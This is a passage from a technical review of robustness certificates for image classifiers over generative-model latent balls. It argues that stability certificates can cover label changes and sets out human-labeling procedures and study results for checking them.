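2. So $0.5-4z_1$ lies between $-0.7$ and 0.9.
3. After clipping, the left stroke's brightness $l$ lies between 0 and 0.9.
4. This is always below 0.95, so the classifier answers "3" for every code in the ball.

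The proof is valid, and the center image is a clear 3, so this ball counts toward certified accuracy. But about 20% of the ball lies on the 5s' side of the true boundary, and the classifier is wrong on all of that part.

| Code | Right stroke | Left stroke | True label | Certified classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0), the center | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.02, 0) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
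| (−0.02, 0) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 5 | **3** | 5 |
| (−0.1, 0), on the edge | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5 | **3** | 5 |
| (−0.12, 0), outside the ball | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The problem with the certificate remains even without the images near the boundary, which people might decline to label because the two strokes are similar shades of gray. If we exclude every image whose strokes differ in brightness by less than 0.5, about 5% of the ball still consists of clear 5s that the classifier labels as 3s.

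A perfect classifier, which compares the two strokes, fails the same test because it correctly outputs "5" at the left edge. Its output is constant only up to a radius of 0.1 around this center, while the flawed classifier's output is constant up to about 0.21. Ranking the two by certified radius would therefore put the flawed classifier first.

### Following a line through the generator

Interval arithmetic works in the example because the networks are tiny, but it is usually too loose for a real generator. If the generator turns one face into another along a latent path, an interval for each pixel also allows the pixel-by-pixel average of the two faces, which looks like a double exposure. The verifier must then prove something about images that the generator never produces. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* points out that every method based on convex sets has this problem,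 since a convex set that contains two images also contains their average. On 100 pairs of MNIST digits, two such methods could not prove anything.

The paper's own verifier, ApproxLine, avoids the problem by checking a straight line between two latent codes instead of a whole ball. It treats the generator and classifier as one network and works through it layer by layer. The networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. A line therefore stays straight except where a unit's input crosses zero, and the verifier splits the line there. It can follow every piece exactly, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of layers. To save memory, ApproxLine replaces each group of short neighboring pieces with a box that contains them. This loses some precision but never leaves out an image on the path.

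Each piece or box has a weight, the share of the original path it covers. The verifier adds up the weights of the parts where the class in question always wins. In the paper's worked example, a box with weight 0.6 lies entirely inside the region for class 1. The remaining piece, with weight 0.4, contains a point where class 2 scores 3 and class 1 scores 2.75. So class 1 wins on at least 60% of the path, and splitting the last piece where the winner changes gives the exact share. Unlike estimates from random samples, these bounds on a probability are guaranteed to hold.

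This approximation lets ApproxLine handle much larger networks than exact methods can. The decoder and the face-attribute detector together had nearly 100,000 neurons. For 100 pairs of celebrity photographs with matching attributes, the upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and each pair took under 30 seconds.

In one test, the path ran from the code of a face to the code of its mirror image, so the head appeared to turn. The verifier proved that the detector's predictions for 32 of 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole path. The predictions should stay constant here, because turning the head doesn't change attributes such as baldness.

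Another test added a mustache to a face. The detector's answer for "mustache" should change, so the test left that attribute out, and 30 of the 40 attributes proved constant. The answer for "no beard" kept its original value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. If the decoder also added a beard on the remaining 16.5%, the detector was right to change its answer there. The bounds measure very precisely how much of the path kept the original answer, but we can't turn them into an error rate without knowing where the true label changed.

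The paper partly anticipates this, saying that the test can check the classifier if we trust the generator, the generator if we trust the classifier, or whether the two are consistent if we trust neither. Consistency is a weak result, however. If the generator removes a smile halfway along the path and the detector's output doesn't change, the test still counts the two networks as consistent.

### Latent balls of learned changes

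In the methods so far, the latent code describes the whole picture. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use a code that describes only a change to a picture. They train a conditional VAE on pairs of images, such as a photograph and the same photograph in fog. Its generator $g(z,x)$ takes the original image $x$ and a code $z$ for the change. The perturbation set of $x$ consists of all the images from a latent ball:

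$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{g(z,x) : \|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

This should help keep the label fixed, because the generator always has access to the original image and the training pairs show changes that leave the object unchanged.

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a good perturbation set should have. The "necessary subset" property requires the set to contain a close approximation of each real changed image $\tilde{x}$. For some code $z$ in the ball and a small error $\delta$,

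$$d\big(g(z,x),\tilde{x}\big)\le\delta$$

The "sufficient likelihood" property requires real changed images to be reasonably probable when we draw random codes from the ball. A conditional VAE provably has both properties if its training loss is low enough.

Neither property limits which other images $\mathcal{S}(x)$ can contain. A set of every possible image would satisfy the necessary subset property with no error. The likelihood property concerns an average, so some codes in the ball can still produce an image of a different class. To keep labels fixed, we would need every image in $\mathcal{S}(x)$ to be close to some real variation of $x$ with the same label. This is the converse of the necessary subset property, and the theorems do not prove it.

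The gap affects attacks and certificates differently. A defender mainly wants the set to miss nothing, which is what the necessary subset property requires. Extra images in the set don't make a certificate false, but they make it harder to obtain. If they belong to another class, the certificate requires the classifier to mislabel them.

Wong and Kolter chose their radii from data. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, such as fog, blur and pixelation, they used radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes for real corruptions, respectively. This is better than picking a round number because it ties the radius to something outside the model, but many codes in the ball still correspond to images that nobody has labeled.

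### Refining a proof that is too loose

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, turned such perturbation sets into formal proofs. For an image $\bar{x}$ with label $\bar{y}$, they want to prove

$$x\in\mathcal{S}(\bar{x})\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=\bar{y}$$

They describe this as checking that the classifier gives the correct label throughout the set. But $\bar{y}$ is the label of the original image, so the formula checks for the correct label only if the generator never changes the class within the set.

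The technical obstacle is the last layer of the generator. Image generators often end in sigmoid functions, smooth S-shaped curves that keep each pixel between 0 and 1, and many exact verifiers accept only functions made of straight pieces. An MNIST generator has 784 of these curves, one for each pixel. Wu and colleagues handle them with a loop:

1. Join the generator and the classifier into one network whose input is the latent code.
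2. Replace each S-curve with a region between two straight lines that contains it.
3. Ask a verifier for a code in the ball that leads to an answer other than $\bar{y}$. If there is none, the proof is complete, because the regions include everything the real curves can do.
4. If the verifier finds a violation, check whether its pixel values lie on the real curves. If they do, the classifier really changes its answer.
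5. If they do not, the violation exists only in the approximation. Add a bound with two straight pieces that excludes it, and go back to step 3.

The loop adds detail only where a false violation shows it is needed. For one pair of MNIST networks and a shear (a sideways slant), the largest radius the verifier could prove averaged 0.104 with the simplest approximation, 0.139 with a more thorough search, and 0.157 with refinement.

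The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified MNIST digits Wu and colleagues could certify, with a limit of 20 minutes for each.

| Learned change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The low numbers for rotation and shear are hard to interpret, because a digit may lack a certificate if the classifier fails, the generator produces an odd image, or the verifier runs out of time. The rows are also not directly comparable. The method scales the radius by a spread that another network computes for each image, so a radius of 0.1 can allow different amounts of change for different images and generators.

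Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They note that when a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. But a successful proof returns no image, so invariance errors are the one kind of mistake this review cannot catch. For example, if the generator turns a 3 into a 5 inside the ball and the classifier keeps answering "3", the verifier finds no counterexample and issues the certificate.

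As a remedy, they propose that people review counterexamples and also validate the changes the generator has learned. They compare this to how verification teams in industry work with product teams to adjust their specifications. They did not do this validation themselves.

Verification researchers have since adopted the problem as a standard test. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included queries in which a generator applies a learned shear to an MNIST digit and feeds the result to a classifier. The report describes the task as certifying that the classifier "correctly classifies all images" in the set of sheared images. However, the competition is about proving the formula, which amounts to proving correct classification only if every sheared image keeps its original label.

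### From one ball to a whole generator

All of these certificates concern one starting image at a time. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed a guarantee for a classifier as a whole. They use a separate generator $G_c$ for each class $c$ and draw random codes. The classifier is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-robust if, for each class,

$$\Pr_{z}\Big(f(G_c(z'))=c \;\text{ for every } z' \text{ with } \|z'-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge1-\delta$$

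So the classifier must be right everywhere in a random ball with probability at least $1-\delta$. This definition comes closest in this section to the right-answer demand, because the generator supplies a label for every image in the ball. With ideal class generators, the definition and the demand are the same.

Fijalkow and Gupta checked how close their generators were to ideal by asking five people to identify 100 generated digits. People correctly identified 96 of them, and the other four were unrecognizable or looked like the wrong digit. A 4% error rate affects more than 4% of latent balls, because each bad image affects every ball that contains its code. If every class generator has this error rate, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 23% of codes lie within distance 1 of a code that generates a bad image. At a radius of 0.3, the minimum is about 7%. For the balls around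 these codes, the definition requires the classifier to give the intended class for an image that does not show it.

People's labels therefore affect how small a $\delta$ we should ask for. Fijalkow and Gupta apply this reasoning to single images, and suggest that a classifier should agree with the intended class on at least 96% of them to match human perception. The allowance for disagreement has to be larger for a ball, and it grows with the radius.

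They did not compute the guarantee for any classifier. Estimating the probability to within about one percentage point would have meant verifying around 10,000 balls. At 30 seconds each, this would have taken about three and a half days, and some checks took minutes. Instead, they searched for counterexamples using random steps or gradients.

But the search uses a different criterion. Fijalkow and Gupta define a "realistic adversarial example" as a generated image with another image nearby in latent space that the classifier labels differently. Such a pair violates the constant-answer demand. If the classifier labels every 8 in a ball as a 3, the ball contains no such pair, even though the classifier clearly fails the definition of robustness. Conversely, if the generator for 8s draws a real 3 near an 8, the 8 counts as a "realistic adversarial example" even when the classifier labels both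 images correctly.

### Smoothing along the directions in which faces vary

Exact proofs are still limited to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size because it uses only the network's predictions. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, takes the most common prediction, and uses the size of the majority to compute a radius within which that prediction cannot change. Wong and Kolter applied it to latent codes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* uses no trained generator and derives the shape of the noise from the data.

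For each face $x$, the method finds the 500 most similar images in the training set, measured by pixel distance. It then computes the main directions $u_j$ in which they vary and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each one. The noise is large in directions where the similar faces differ a lot and almost zero elsewhere. We can write the perturbed images as

$$G_x(v)=x+\sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}\,v_j\,u_j$$

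This is a linear generator with $x$ at the center of its latent space. The certificate covers a ball $\|v\|_2\le r$, with $r$ measured in local standard deviations. The generator maps this ball to an ellipsoid in pixel space.

At noise level $\sigma=1$, the method certified the correct smile prediction for 86 of 100 test faces, compared with 45 for ordinary smoothing.

Only a small part of this improvement comes from following the shape of the data closely. At the same nominal noise level, ordinary noise is more than six times as large in pixel space as the data-shaped noise, so two controls matched the overall size. Certified accuracy was 47% with ordinary noise reduced to that size, and 82% with noise of that size restricted to the same directions as the data-shaped noise but equally strong in all of them. Restricting the directions therefore matters most, and scaling the noise by the local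 variance adds four faces out of 100.

**The largest possible radius.** The method adds noise 100 times and allows a failure probability of 0.001. If all 100 answers agree, the lower bound on the true share of that answer is the value $p$ for which 100 agreeing answers would have a probability of only 0.001, so $p^{100}=0.001$. The standard smoothing formula then gives

$$r_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/100}\big)\approx\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.933)\approx1.50\,\sigma$$

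The number of noise samples limits the radius of every certificate in the main experiment, however stable the classifier is. With 1,000 samples, the limit would be about $2.46\,\sigma$.

The reported averages fit this calculation. At $\sigma=1$, the average radius was 1.157 for manifold smoothing and exactly 1.500 for ordinary smoothing. Ordinary smoothing never abstained, so for each face, all 100 noisy copies got the same answer. As the previous section described, its answer at this noise level mostly no longer depends on whether the face is smiling. It reaches the largest radius the settings allow because it gives nearly every face the same answer, as the flawed classifier in the two-digit example did on a smaller scale.

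The paper reports that its sample faces with manifold noise include altered smiles, open and closed mouths, and changes in eye shape and skin tone. An altered smile might be a different kind of smile or no smile at all. If the smile is gone, the true label for a smile classifier has changed, and a certificate that covered the image would guarantee a wrong answer.

The pictures are samples of the noise and mostly lie outside the certified region, so they do not show that this happens. A noise sample with 500 independent coordinates has a typical length of $\sqrt{500}\,\sigma\approx22\,\sigma$, about 15 times the largest certified radius. The region is also small compared with the distances between real faces. When a method measures 500 neighboring faces in units of their own spread and keeps every direction in which they vary, any two of them are $\sqrt{2\times499}\approx31.6$ units apart.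 A ball of radius 1.5 can therefore contain at most one of the 500 faces that determined its shape.

This does not prove that the label stays the same inside the region. The certificate also covers steps in a single direction, and a step of up to 1.5 standard deviations along one of the main directions could visibly change the face a lot. If that direction controls the mouth, a slight smile might disappear. Finding out requires asking people to label faces from inside the region, and neither the paper nor its appendices report any human labels for perturbed faces. The 86% therefore means that the smoothed classifier is right about 86 original faces and gives the same answer throughout the region around each, up to the small failure probability. It may still be wrong about some faces in those regions.

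The guarantee assumes that the shape of the noise stays fixed. If someone moves from a face $x$ to a nearby face $z$, the certificate covers the answer for $z$ with the noise calculated for $x$. A system that received $z$ as a new photograph would calculate new noise from the neighbors of $z$, and the certificate does not cover that answer. The paper states that it holds the noise fixed, and cites earlier work showing that input-dependent noise can invalidate a guarantee unless the noise changes slowly.

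### When stability is enough

A defender of these methods can reply that a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. The randomized smoothing paper describes its aim as showing that a prediction is stable as well as correct, and a proof of stability can be valid without proving accuracy. In this sense, none of the certificates above is false, including the one for the ball with two digits.

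Stability is enough if other evidence shows that the true label is the same throughout the ball. A classifier that is certified stable and correct at the center is then correct everywhere in the ball. Stability is also enough when the scene determines the label and the latent code changes only how the scene looks. Wong and Kolter's second dataset contains scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and the task is to identify the materials in them. A wooden table is still wooden in dim light. The same is true of the turning head if the generator changes only the lighting or the angle.

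Sometimes a user cares about consistency for its own sake. If a system compresses the same photograph in two slightly different ways, the two copies should get the same answer, even if it is wrong. A certificate that covers both copies guarantees this without reference to the true label.

Other cases depend on the task. The randomized smoothing paper gives the example of a lesion in an X-ray that is slightly larger or smaller. A classifier that detects lesions should give the same answer for both sizes, but one that grades lesions by size should change its answer at the threshold between two grades. A certificate for a region that crosses this threshold would be evidence against the grading classifier.

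The defense does not justify using the certified radius as a score. A higher score should mean a better classifier, but beyond the nearest true boundary it means a worse one. This affects most balls at the larger radii. For an unconditional generator with ten equally common classes, at most 11% of balls of radius 1 contain only one true label. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with pixel certificates on MNIST, where a classifier provably kept the original label for digits that had been altered until people saw them as something else.

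One repair is to cap the score at the true boundary, making it $\min(r,\rho)$, where $r$ is the certified radius and $\rho$ is the distance from the code to the nearest label change. In the two-digit example, $\rho$ is 0.1, so the flawed classifier and the perfect one would get the same score for that ball. The flawed classifier's mistakes would count against it at codes between $-0.1125$ and 0, where it is wrong at the center. For a real generator nobody knows $\rho$, and an estimate that is too large would still give credit for some of the mistakes.

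## Using human label judgments to check a latent ball

To check whether a latent ball contains more than one true label, a tester can generate images from it and ask people to label them. A single image that people clearly assign to another class proves that the label changes within the ball. If they find no such image, the label could still change somewhere in the ball, because people can look at only a few of its infinitely many images.

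### The procedure

1. Choose the codes. Include the center of the ball, a random sample from the whole ball, and any codes that a search for label changes has turned up. Keep these groups separate in the results.
2. Generate the images at a size that people can read. Hide the center image, the class given to the generator and the classifier's answer.
3. Ask each judge which class the image shows, and offer "none of these" as an option.
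4. Mix in real images with known labels, in random order and at the same size and quality.
5. Fix the number of judges per image and the agreement rule before collecting any answers.
6. Report separately how many images kept the center's label, changed it, had no label, or divided the judges.

For the random sample, the codes should be uniform over the ball. To get one in $d$ dimensions, draw a standard Gaussian vector $g$ and a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, and set

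$$z=z_0+\eta\,U^{1/d}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The center of the ball needs checking because the generator's copy of a real image may already show something else. *VLTest* (2026) edits pictures through a generator's latent codes to test models that answer questions about the pictures. As measured by its automated judge, encoding and decoding a picture without editing it changed the correct answer for 2% to 6% of the inputs.

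The "none of these" option matters because without it a judge has to name a digit even for a blur, and that answer would then look like a label change. Song and colleagues gave their crowd workers such an option.

Having the judges label real images shows how often they make mistakes. If they misread 1% of ordinary digits, a sample of 300 generated images will contain about three apparent label changes even if no label has changed.

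The agreement rule determines what happens to ambiguous images. The table compares some rules for a clear image and an ambiguous one, assuming that the judges answer independently. Each judge reads the clear image correctly 95% of the time and is equally likely to call the ambiguous one a 3 or a 5.

| Rule | Clear image gets its correct label | Ambiguous image gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 judges | 90% | 50% |
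| At least 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 100% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 98% | 38% |
| All of 5 | 77% | 6% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 91% | 2% |
| At least 15 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 4% |

With two judges, half of the evenly ambiguous images get the same label from both, and half of those count as label changes. A simple majority of five is worse, since it always produces a label. Two judges are enough for a rough estimate over many images. But if a claim depends on one image, such as the only label change in a certified ball, it is worth showing that image to 20 people.

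### Two large studies of generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, hired 220 crowd workers to label images from five test generators, programs that alter an image until a classifier changes its answer. Every search started from a 5 in MNIST or SVHN, or from a pizza in ImageNet. Two workers labeled each image. For MNIST and SVHN, they chose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit" ("not a house number" for SVHN). ImageNet has too many classes to list, so they chose between pizza, the classifier's answer, another real object and no real object. Each survey included one obvious image to catch inattentive workers.

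Two of the programs work inside an image generator. Sinvad adds random noise to one coordinate of the latent code at a time, and Feature Perturbations alters the output of the generator's first layers. The counts below follow from the percentages that Riccio and Tonella report.

| Program and dataset | Images | Label kept | Label not kept | No label | Judges split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad, MNIST | 100 | 56 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
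| Feature Perturbations, MNIST | 100 | 50 | 43 | 1 | 6 |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 100 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 26 |
| Feature Perturbations, SVHN | 100 | 28 | 33 | 14 | 25 |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A split here means only one of the two judges considered the image valid, so "label not kept" may include images that the judges read as two different digits.

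Sinvad's result on SVHN shows why the outcomes need separate columns. The published validity rate is 90%, because people recognized a digit in 67 of the 74 images on which the judges agreed. But only 6 of the 100 images were confirmed classifier errors, and most of the others no longer showed a 5.

The classifier may be wrong more often than these figures suggest, because SVHN photographs are hard to read even when unaltered. They are small and often include neighboring digits. Another of the five programs, DLFuzz, adds faint pixel noise, yet people read only half of its valid SVHN images as 5s. Noise that people barely notice should not turn half of the 5s into other digits, although DLFuzz sets no limit on how much noise can build up. Including unaltered SVHN photographs in the same surveys would have shown how many 5s people misread anyway.

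Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of generator in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, using the same search program for each so that differences in the search would not affect the comparison. For each task, they tried 100 starting codes per generator and kept those whose images the classifier labeled correctly. The program then mutated and recombined these codes until the classifier's answer changed. They ran 182 surveys with 364 participants, again with two judges per image.

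The VAEs started from encoded test images. The GANs took the intended class as an input. The diffusion model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapted to each dataset, took the class as a text prompt. The table gives the results for the larger of two initial step sizes. "Valid" is the share of changed answers for which both judges saw some class in the image, and "kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

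| Task | VAE: valid | VAE: kept | GAN: valid | GAN: kept | Diffusion: valid | Diffusion: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 49% | 70% | 63% | 40% | 34% |
| SVHN | 39% | 31% | 36% | 50% | 23% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 33% | 32% | 23% | 62% | 69% |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 100% | 64% | 84% | 32% | 94% | 56% |
| ImageNet pizzas | 80% | 75% | 87% | 51% | 100% | 86% |

Over all 15 combinations, the program found 1,104 changed answers at this step size. People saw a valid image in 687 of these cases and the original class in 363, so they confirmed 33% of the changed answers as errors. At the smaller step size, they confirmed 271 of 715, or 38%.

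The GANs and the diffusion model both received the intended class, yet people read many of their images as something else. For the diffusion model, part of the reason may be the guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the starting images but only 1.4 during the search. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is also old, so its poor results on digits may not hold for newer models.

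The two studies' validity rates are not directly comparable. Riccio and Tonella removed images with split votes before calculating the rate, while the percentages from Maryam and colleagues are shares of all changed answers, including those with split votes. Sinvad's validity rate on SVHN would be 67% instead of 90% if calculated the second way.

Neither study shows what share of a latent ball changes label. The program in the second study doubled its step whenever it stopped making progress, so the initial step size does not limit how far a code moved. More importantly, both studies kept only images for which the classifier changed its prediction. A certified ball contains no such images, so this kind of search would never return a label change there.

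### Why in-distribution checks miss label changes

Asking people is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the check. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) train a VAE on the classifier's training data. A VAE reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so they reject any image whose reconstruction differs too much from the original. They choose the threshold using images from a different dataset as examples of invalid inputs. SelfOracle, a similar method, sets its threshold from the training images alone.

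Both methods accepted all 100 of Sinvad's SVHN images, although Riccio and Tonella found that people still saw a 5 in only a few of them. The methods did what their design allows. They estimate whether an image $x$ resembles the training data as a whole, which is roughly the first quantity below. The label depends on the second:

$$p(x)=\sum_{y}p(y)\,p(x|y),\qquad p(y|x)=\frac{p(y)\,p(x|y)}{p(x)}$$

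If a 5 turns into a clear 3, $p(x)$ can be as high as before, because the training data contain plenty of 3s. The change is in $p(y|x)$, which a classifier estimates. Even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ would not be enough to detect the change of label, because it does not include the label.

These checks are not fully reliable for validity either, agreeing with people 78% of the time on average. The method from Dola and colleagues rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that both judges had recognized, apparently because the noise turned MNIST's completely black backgrounds slightly gray. On ImageNet, both methods accepted all the images, including four from Sinvad that people rejected because their familiar low-level features did not form a recognizable object.

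*DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on people's verdicts about which images are valid. The network's verdicts matched people's better than those of six other automated methods, including multimodal language models, and it was up to 14% more accurate than the best of them. That makes it a good filter for malformed images. But its training labels are only "valid" and "invalid", so it will probably accept a 5 that has become a clear 3.

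### Truncation

A tester can also try to get better images from the generator. StyleGAN first maps the random code to an intermediate code $w$, and a common method called truncation moves $w$ toward the average code $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0<\psi\le1$$

A value of $\psi=1$ leaves the code unchanged. Lower values usually give more typical and less varied images.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) tests how truncation affects people's judgments. Its main search mixes the code of one class with that of another until the classifier's prediction changes. Two assessors, knowing only the source class, then judged 25 of the resulting images for each setting and discussed disagreements. On MNIST, they accepted 44% as valid examples of the source class without truncation and 80% at $\psi=0.6$. On CIFAR-10, the rate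 rose from 52% to 68%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the rate was 92% even without truncation.

With 25 images per setting, these rates are rough. The exact 95% confidence interval is 24% to 65% for the first MNIST rate and 59% to 93% for the second. Truncation probably helps, but the data do not show that 0.6 is the best value, because the rate at 0.5 was 68%, a difference of only three images.

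Truncation also multiplies the distance between any two intermediate codes by $\psi$, so a radius of 1 among codes truncated at 0.6 corresponds to a radius of about 1.67 among the original codes. Anyone claiming robustness should therefore state whether the radius applies before or after truncation. The images also became less varied at 0.6, so a test on them covers less of what the generator can produce.

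Truncation moves the code, so it can itself change an image's label. In a second search, Merabishvili and colleagues changed only $\psi$, lowering it until the classifier's prediction changed. The assessors rejected six of the 25 MNIST images. A tester who uses truncation to clean up an image should therefore label the cleaned-up version instead of reusing the old label.

### Random codes and the worst case

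Suppose a tester draws 300 random codes from a latent ball, and people see the original class in every image. If a share $p$ of the ball had a different label, the chance of missing it 300 times in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that remains plausible:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

If the judges miss no label changes, we can be 95% confident that the label changes in less than about 1% of the ball. If they miss one change in ten, the limit rises to about 1.1%.

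This is a useful result for someone who cares about typical images. It is almost no evidence for a label-constant ball, because a high-dimensional ball can contain a whole region of another class that takes up hardly any of its volume. If a flat class boundary crosses a ball of radius 1 at distance $h$ from the center, the share of the ball beyond it is

$$\frac{\int_h^1(1-t^2)^{(d-1)/2}\,dt}{\int_{-1}^1(1-t^2)^{(d-1)/2}\,dt}$$

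For a boundary halfway out, $h=0.5$, the share is 20% in two dimensions, 4% in ten, and about $3.8\times10^{-8}$ in 100. In 100 dimensions, the 300 random codes would have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of including at least one label change. A 95% chance would require about 80 million codes.

Random sampling detects boundaries that pass close to the center. In 100 dimensions, 16% of the ball lies beyond a boundary at a tenth of the radius from the center, and 2% lies beyond one at a fifth, so a sample of 300 codes would almost certainly include some from beyond either boundary. At three tenths of the radius, the share is 0.1%, and about three in four such samples would include no codes from beyond the boundary.

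If the 300 codes come from 300 randomly chosen balls, one from each, rather than from a single ball, the 1% limit applies to the share of codes that change label, averaged over balls. It doesn't limit how many of the balls contain a label change somewhere.

Testing a claim about the worst case requires a directed search for label changes. This can be easy, because the direction only has to be roughly right. If the label boundary is flat and lies halfway between the ball's center and its surface, any straight path from the center within 60 degrees of the shortest route to the boundary will cross it before leaving the ball. In 100 dimensions, random directions are almost never within that angle.

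One simple search starts at the center of the ball, moves toward a code for each of the other classes, and stops at the edge. For ten digits, this gives nine images to show to people. If the judges see the original digit in all nine, the tester can try other target codes or follow the gradient of a separate classifier, as Kindermans and Staats did. The certified classifier is a poor guide because it may fail to respond to the changes the search is meant to find.

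A person can also steer the search by adjusting the latent code and watching the image. The hand-made pixel changes in Tramèr and colleagues' study suggest this is worth the effort.

A search that finds no label change may have missed one. A tester can check the search by running it on larger balls until people see a change. If it finds changes at radius 0.6 but not at 0.5, a claim that the label stays the same within 0.5 is risky. If it finds nothing even at radius 5 in an unconditional generator, the search is probably failing.

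### Images that divide the judges

A directed search is likely to find images near a class boundary, where people disagree most. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) generated such images with Mimicry, a program that mixes StyleGAN codes from two classes until the classifier gives both about the same probability. For each dataset, about 20 people looked at ten of the resulting images and ticked every class they could recognize, or "not applicable".

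On MNIST, people recognized some digit 96.5% of the time. They saw the original digit 46% of the time and the one mixed into it 42% of the time. These averages could mean that each image divided the judges about equally, or that everyone saw the original digit in half of the images and the new one in the other half. In the second case, none of the images are ambiguous, and half of them are clear label changes. To tell the cases apart, a study has to report the votes for each image.

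People found the ImageNet photographs harder. They recognized the original class 19% of the time and the new one 6%, but they saw some listed class in 71% of cases, so many of the images must have looked like a third class. A survey that offered only the two classes in the mixture would have missed this.

**Soft labels.** The votes for an image can serve as a soft label, such as 60% for 3 and 40% for 5. Any single answer from the classifier then agrees with at most 60% of judges, so neither 3 nor 5 should count as a plain error. Soft labels need many judges, because the standard error of the vote share for an evenly ambiguous image is about 11 percentage points with 20 judges and 22 points with five. It also helps to report how the results depend on the cutoff, such as how many images at least 50%, 70% or 90% of judges assign to a new class. If a ball contains label changes only at the lowest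 cutoff, the problem with the certificate is mostly ambiguous images. If some remain at 90%, the certificate covers clear images that the classifier gets wrong.

**Viewing time.** Judges who see an image briefly give a first impression, as they did for Gaziv and colleagues. With unlimited time, they can check whether a faint stroke closes a loop. Brief and unlimited viewing can both be reasonable, but the choice may change the label an image gets, which would move the estimated class boundary. Judges should see the real images under the same time limit. If they start to misread those, the limit also accounts for some of the apparent label changes.

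Researchers can ask judges whether an image still shows its original class instead of asking them to name the class. This is faster, but it suggests the expected answer. Merabishvili and colleagues gave assessors the source class and asked, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" A judge may well accept a shape between a 3 and a 5 as whichever of the two digits the question names. This would hide label changes and make a latent ball look safer than it is. A "no" is also hard to interpret, since the image may show another digit or no digit at all. The 56% of untruncated MNIST images that the assessors rejected could be either.

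Merabishvili and colleagues did not compare this yes-or-no question with an open one, so the size of the bias in their results is unknown. A tester can measure it by showing the same images to two groups of judges, asking one group to name the class and the other to answer yes or no. For the yes-or-no group, some of the real images should be paired with the wrong class. If judges accept clear 5s as 3s, the question is unsuitable even for easy images. If the two groups differ only on ambiguous images, the wording affects the judgments that determine where the label changes.

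### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, could label far more images than people can. *VLTest* uses one, Llama-4-Maverick, to judge edited inputs used to test other models. For each edited input, the judge receives the original with its correct answer and decides whether the edit preserves that answer, changes it, or makes the input invalid, though it can also abstain. It receives the tested model's answer only in a separate step, where it decides whether that answer is correct.

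The judge assessed 148,314 inputs for which a tested model had changed its answer. It confirmed a model error in 82% of them and found that the correct answer had changed in 15%. In most of the rest, the input was invalid or the model's answer was right but worded differently.

Nine graduate students then labeled samples of the results. Two of them labeled each input without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. Depending on the task and the test method, the students agreed with 85% to 94% of the confirmed errors and 85% to 95% of the judge's rejections. Many of these figures come from small samples. For one method that edits only the image, the students agreed with 37 of 40 confirmed errors, or 92.5%, with an exact 95% interval of 79.6% to 98.4%.

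This is good enough to correct a rough count of changed answers, but not to support a claim that fewer than 1% of images change label. The judge missed some real changes of the correct answer, which is the most harmful kind of mistake when checking a latent ball. Because the judge is given the original answer, it may also have the same bias as a person who is asked about the original class.

Handwritten digits may be difficult for such judges, because a small difference in shape can decide the class. *VLTest* used photographs. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's scores with people's ratings of 500 generated images and found a rank correlation of 0.87, but agreement was weaker for images containing text, where the exact shapes of the characters matter. The scores measured how well each image matched its prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about class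 labels.

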